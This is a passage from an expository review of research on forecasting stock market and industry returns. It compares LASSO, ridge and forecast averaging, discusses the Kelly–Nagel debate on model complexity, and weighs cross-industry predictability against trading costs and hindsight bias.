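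The penalized regressions were at an unfair disadvantage because they had to estimate their coefficients on the 12 training months and used the 120 validation months only to choose the penalty. When Feng and colleagues swapped the two periods, LASSO, ridge and the elastic net improved markedly, and ridge became the best method for forecasts two years ahead. The table is therefore poor evidence that combination beats shrinkage.

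The long-horizon figures also need caution, because the test contains only about six separate two-year spans. By Campbell and Thompson's reasoning, an R-squared of 66% would imply implausibly large profits. With data extended to December 2024, the blend still outperformed at the one-month horizon, but the gains were weaker overall.

### Thousands of predictors and twelve months of returns

Some researchers have tried very large models. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024), Bryan Kelly, Semyon Malamud and Kangying Zhou turn 15 familiar predictors into as many as 12,000. Each new predictor is the sine or cosine of a random weighted sum of the originals. They fit ridge regressions with these predictors, using windows as short as 12 months, and use the forecasts to decide how much to hold in stocks. The strategy's performance generally improved as the number of predictors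 grew.

When a model has 12,000 coefficients and only 12 returns to fit, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the past perfectly, and ridge regression selects one in which they are small. Kelly and colleagues argue that a very large model can approximate an unknown nonlinear relationship better than a small one, and that with enough shrinkage this benefit outweighs the extra variance. They also stress that a forecast with a negative R-squared can still help an investor.

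Stefan Nagel disputes what the model has learned in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (2025). When predictors far outnumber observations, a ridge forecast is a weighted sum of the returns in the window. With a heavy penalty it is approximately proportional to

Σ_s exp(−d(s)²/2) × y(s+1)

where d(s) is a scaled distance between the original predictors today and in month s. Returns that followed similar conditions get more weight. But the predictors move slowly, so within a 12-month window the most similar months are nearly always the most recent ones. The forecast is then close to an average of the past year's returns that favours recent months, which is a momentum strategy.

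Suppose the squared distance grows by 0.2 with each month further back. The most recent return then has a weight of 0.90 and the oldest one 0.30. If the predictors become twice as volatile, the squared distance grows four times as fast and the weights become 0.67 and 0.01. The sum of all the weights falls by about 70%, so the same past returns produce a much smaller forecast. The method therefore takes a smaller position in stocks in turbulent periods, whatever the returns in the window were.

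A momentum strategy that makes smaller bets in turbulent periods happened to do well in the historical data. To test whether the method was learning from the data or just benefiting from this coincidence, Nagel ran it on artificial data in which returns tend to reverse. A model that could learn from its training window should have bet on reversals, but the method still followed momentum and did badly.

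This critique removes most of the support for the best-known stock market result, because twelve monthly returns contain very little information about 15 predictors, and expanding those predictors to 12,000 adds no information. It doesn't refute the theoretical argument, since a large, heavily penalized model can beat a small one when there is enough data.

### From the market to its industries

Industry returns provide more series to forecast, but fewer independent tests than there are industries. Kong and colleagues divide the US market into 33 industries and forecast each industry's return one month ahead from 1966 to 2004. They average single-predictor forecasts, first using the 14 economic variables and then using the previous month's returns of 15 industries. They chose those 15 using only data from before 1966.

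| | 14 economic variables | 15 lagged industry returns |
|---|---|---|
| R-squared for the whole market | 1.09% | 0.21% |
| Industries with a significant gain | 23 of 33 | 16 of 33 |
| Average industry R-squared in recessions | 1.64% | 2.38% |
| Average industry R-squared in expansions | 0.38% | 0.21% |

Most of these studies judge significance with a test by Todd Clark and Kenneth West, which adds back the average squared gap between the forecast and the historical average. A useless predictor would cause that much extra error on average. The test therefore measures evidence that a predictive relationship exists, and a forecast can pass it while being less accurate than the historical average. The nine-predictor models of Elliott and colleagues passed with a p-value of 0.046, although their R-squared was −6.1%.

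Most of the success in forecasting industry returns with economic variables came from forecasting the whole market. Kong and colleagues also forecast each industry's return by multiplying the forecast for the whole market by the industry's beta, a measure of how strongly its return moves with the market's. This method alone gave significant gains in 30 of the 33 industries, and the forecasts built for each industry improved significantly on it in only two.

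The predictive power of lagged industry returns varied much more across industries. The R-squared was above 2% for construction, textiles, furniture, printing and miscellaneous manufacturing, but below 0.1% for ten industries, including oil, food, chemicals and utilities. In eight industries, lagged industry returns added significantly to what the market forecast explained.

Differences by company size were even larger. Lagged industry returns had an R-squared of 5.85% for the smallest tenth of companies and −0.24% for the largest. Slow reactions to news could cause this, but so could stale prices, which make returns look predictable in a way investors can't profit from. If a small company's shares don't trade on the last day of the month, that day's news shows up in the next month's recorded return instead.

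Most of the industry gains also came during recessions, which make up only 65 of the 468 months. One explanation is that investors demand a higher return when the economy is weak, and economic variables track this. A less favourable interpretation is that the evidence depends on a few unusual episodes.

### Choosing among the lagged returns of thirty industries

Rapach, Strauss and colleagues (2015), in *Industry Interdependencies and Cross-Industry Return Predictability*, use selection instead of averaging. To predict the return of each of 30 industries, they apply adaptive LASSO to the previous month's returns of all 30. The economic idea, from Harrison Hong, Walter Torous and Rossen Valkanov, is that investors who specialize in one industry notice news about it at once, but investors elsewhere need time to work out what it means for their own companies. A jump in one industry's share prices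 may then predict later moves in the share prices of its customers, suppliers and competitors.

The links that LASSO found make economic sense. In data from 1960 to 2014, it selected the lagged return of the financial industry for 22 of the 30 industries, always with a positive coefficient. Banks with more capital can lend more easily to other industries. The lagged returns of industries that produce raw materials often had negative coefficients for industries later in the production chain, whose costs rise when materials become more expensive. The published article's appendix, *Internet Appendix for "Industry Return Predictability"* (2019), has similar results through 2016, with LASSO selecting the oil industry's lagged return for 13 industries, always with a negative coefficient.

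The appendix also shows why some form of shrinkage is necessary. A least-squares regression on all 30 lagged returns has an average in-sample R-squared of 6.6% across the industries, but 30 useless predictors would produce about 4.4% over 684 months. The true R-squared is therefore nearer to 2.3%, about half of the 4.4% required for such a regression to forecast as accurately as the historical average.

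To measure the value of the forecasts, Rapach and colleagues rank the industries every month, buy the top tenth and sell the bottom tenth short. From 1985 to 2014, this industry-rotation portfolio returned an average of 9.22% a year. Its alpha, the part of the return that exposure to common risk factors doesn't explain, was 11.32% a year. The published version, *Industry return predictability* (Rapach, Strauss and colleagues, 2019), reports an alpha of over 8%.

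The strategy did more than bet on recent winners, since a portfolio that ranked industries by their returns over the past year behaved very differently and had no significant alpha. The profits may not have required LASSO, however. Rapach and colleagues also found that lagged industry returns help predict later returns when they used principal components and partial least squares. Kong and colleagues tested a rotation strategy that put everything into the industry with the highest averaged forecast, and it usually had a higher Sharpe ratio than the same strategy based on historical average returns.

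Two other studies select predictors from lagged returns. Ellington, Stamatogiannis and Zheng (2022) found that the oil, telecommunications and finance industries predicted others on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges. Selecting predictors with LASSO and then estimating the model by least squares gave better out-of-sample forecasts than a range of benchmarks. Chinco, Clark-Joseph and Ye (2017), in *Sparse Signals in the Cross-Section of Returns*, used LASSO to forecast returns one minute ahead from the lagged returns of the whole cross-section of stocks.

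### Does selection suit industry links and averaging suit economic variables?

In theory, the better method could depend on the kind of predictor. Suppose 30 lagged industry returns all have a correlation of 0.6 with each other because they all move with the market. Averaging 30 one-predictor regressions keeps 61% of the coefficient on their shared movement, but only 1.3% of the coefficient on any difference between industries. If good news for finance and bad news for oil both help car makers, the useful signal is the difference between finance and oil returns. Averaging removes nearly all of that signal, while LASSO can keep those two predictors and drop the rest.

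The results of Kong and colleagues suggest that economic variables help predict an industry's returns mostly by predicting the return of the whole market. Many of these variables are weak, noisy measures of the same state of the economy, so averaging suits them better than LASSO does.

*Portfolio Optimization with Industry Return Prediction Models* (Bessler and Wolff, 2017) forecasts the returns of six US industries one month ahead from 1989 to 2013. Its 19 predictors include valuation ratios, interest rates, economic indicators and trading signals such as momentum. A combination that gave more weight to forecasts with smaller past errors beat the historical average significantly in five of the six industries, as did a forecast using one factor from the three-pass regression filter. Principal components did so in two industries, least squares on all 19 predictors in two, and LASSO in one.

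Averaging also did better when it used every predictor. When Bessler and Wolff dropped the predictors with insignificant coefficients before combining the rest, the test statistic weakened in all six industries.

The count slightly understates LASSO's performance, because its R-squared was above 0.5% in three industries, though only one result was significant. None of the 19 predictors is the lagged return of another industry, so the study can't show whether selection would have been the better method with such predictors. No study appears to test both methods on both kinds of predictor with the same industries and dates.

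The results of Kong and colleagues also count against a strict version of the argument, since averaging lagged industry returns worked well for construction and textiles. Some industries may react late to news about the whole market, and an average captures that. Forecasters can also combine methods. Han, He and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-sectional expected returns*, use LASSO selection with forecast averaging to predict differences in return between individual stocks.

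### One model for all stocks or one for each sector

Witter (2025) compared a single neural network trained on all US stocks with separate networks for each sector. The single network predicted better, especially early in the test. The separate networks could have learned relationships specific to a sector, but each had much less data to learn from.

The penalized linear regressions of Evgeniou, Guecioueur and Prieto, by contrast, did better when fitted separately. The two results are compatible because a linear regression has far fewer coefficients than a neural network, so it needs less data for the benefit of a separate model to exceed the added estimation error. Witter's separate networks did worst early on, when they had the least data, which fits this explanation.

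### What an investor could keep

Trading costs may wipe out the gains from forecasting returns, even when the forecasts have real predictive ability. Elliott and colleagues report certainty equivalent gains of about 2% a year at best, before trading costs. These costs are a greater concern for industry rotation because the ranking of industries can change every month. An investor who holds one dollar of long positions and one dollar of short positions, and replaces all of them each month, trades four dollars a month, or 48 dollars a year. A cost of 0.1% per dollar traded would reduce the annual return by 4.8 percentage points, about half of the 9.22% in the 2015 study. Replacing half of the positions each month would reduce it by 2.4 points.

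Feng and colleagues do allow for costs, at half a percentage point. Most of the Sharpe ratios for their blended forecasts were still above 0.5 and higher than those for the historical average. But their test starts in 2007 and ends before the pandemic, so it covers only one recession.

The use of hindsight in choosing predictors is harder to correct. A researcher can estimate every coefficient from past data and still use predictors that nobody had thought of at the time. The ratio of investment to capital was the best single predictor in the test by Elliott and colleagues, which starts in 1965, but the economist John Cochrane didn't propose it until 1991. Averaging reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to choose the predictors. Lagged industry returns are less vulnerable, since an investor in 1965 could have listed the industries.

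Publication may also weaken a predictor, as investors who read about it trade on it. In 2016, David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 published predictors of differences in return between stocks. Profits from trading on them were 26% lower after the end of the original sample and 58% lower after publication. The first drop suggests that some of the original findings were luck, and the further drop after publication suggests that investors learned from them. In *Global Tactical Sector Allocation* (2011), Doeswijk and van Vliet built ten global sector indices going back to 1970, partly to check whether known strategies kept working after publication. They found significant returns for several, including momentum.

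An investor can limit the damage from bad forecasts by relying on them less. The Black-Litterman model, which Bessler and Wolff use, does this by applying shrinkage to the portfolio. It starts from the returns that would justify holding a benchmark portfolio and moves towards the forecasts only as far as their past accuracy warrants. If past errors are very large, the investor holds the benchmark. Bessler and Wolff's portfolios did significantly better with industry forecasts than with historical averages. They warn, however, that fund managers would find it hard to keep such gains, partly because successful funds attract more money than they can invest equally well.

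More accurate forecasts are not always worth more to an investor. When Elliott and colleagues used past data to choose the settings for Bayesian model averaging, its forecasts were less accurate than the historical average but worth 0.54% a year more. Davide Pettenuzzo and Francesco Ravazzolo (2016) therefore weight models by the utility their past forecasts would have produced, instead of by their accuracy. In their tests on the US market and on industries, this beat existing combination methods in both accuracy and value to an investor. However, a single very bad month can dominate past utility.
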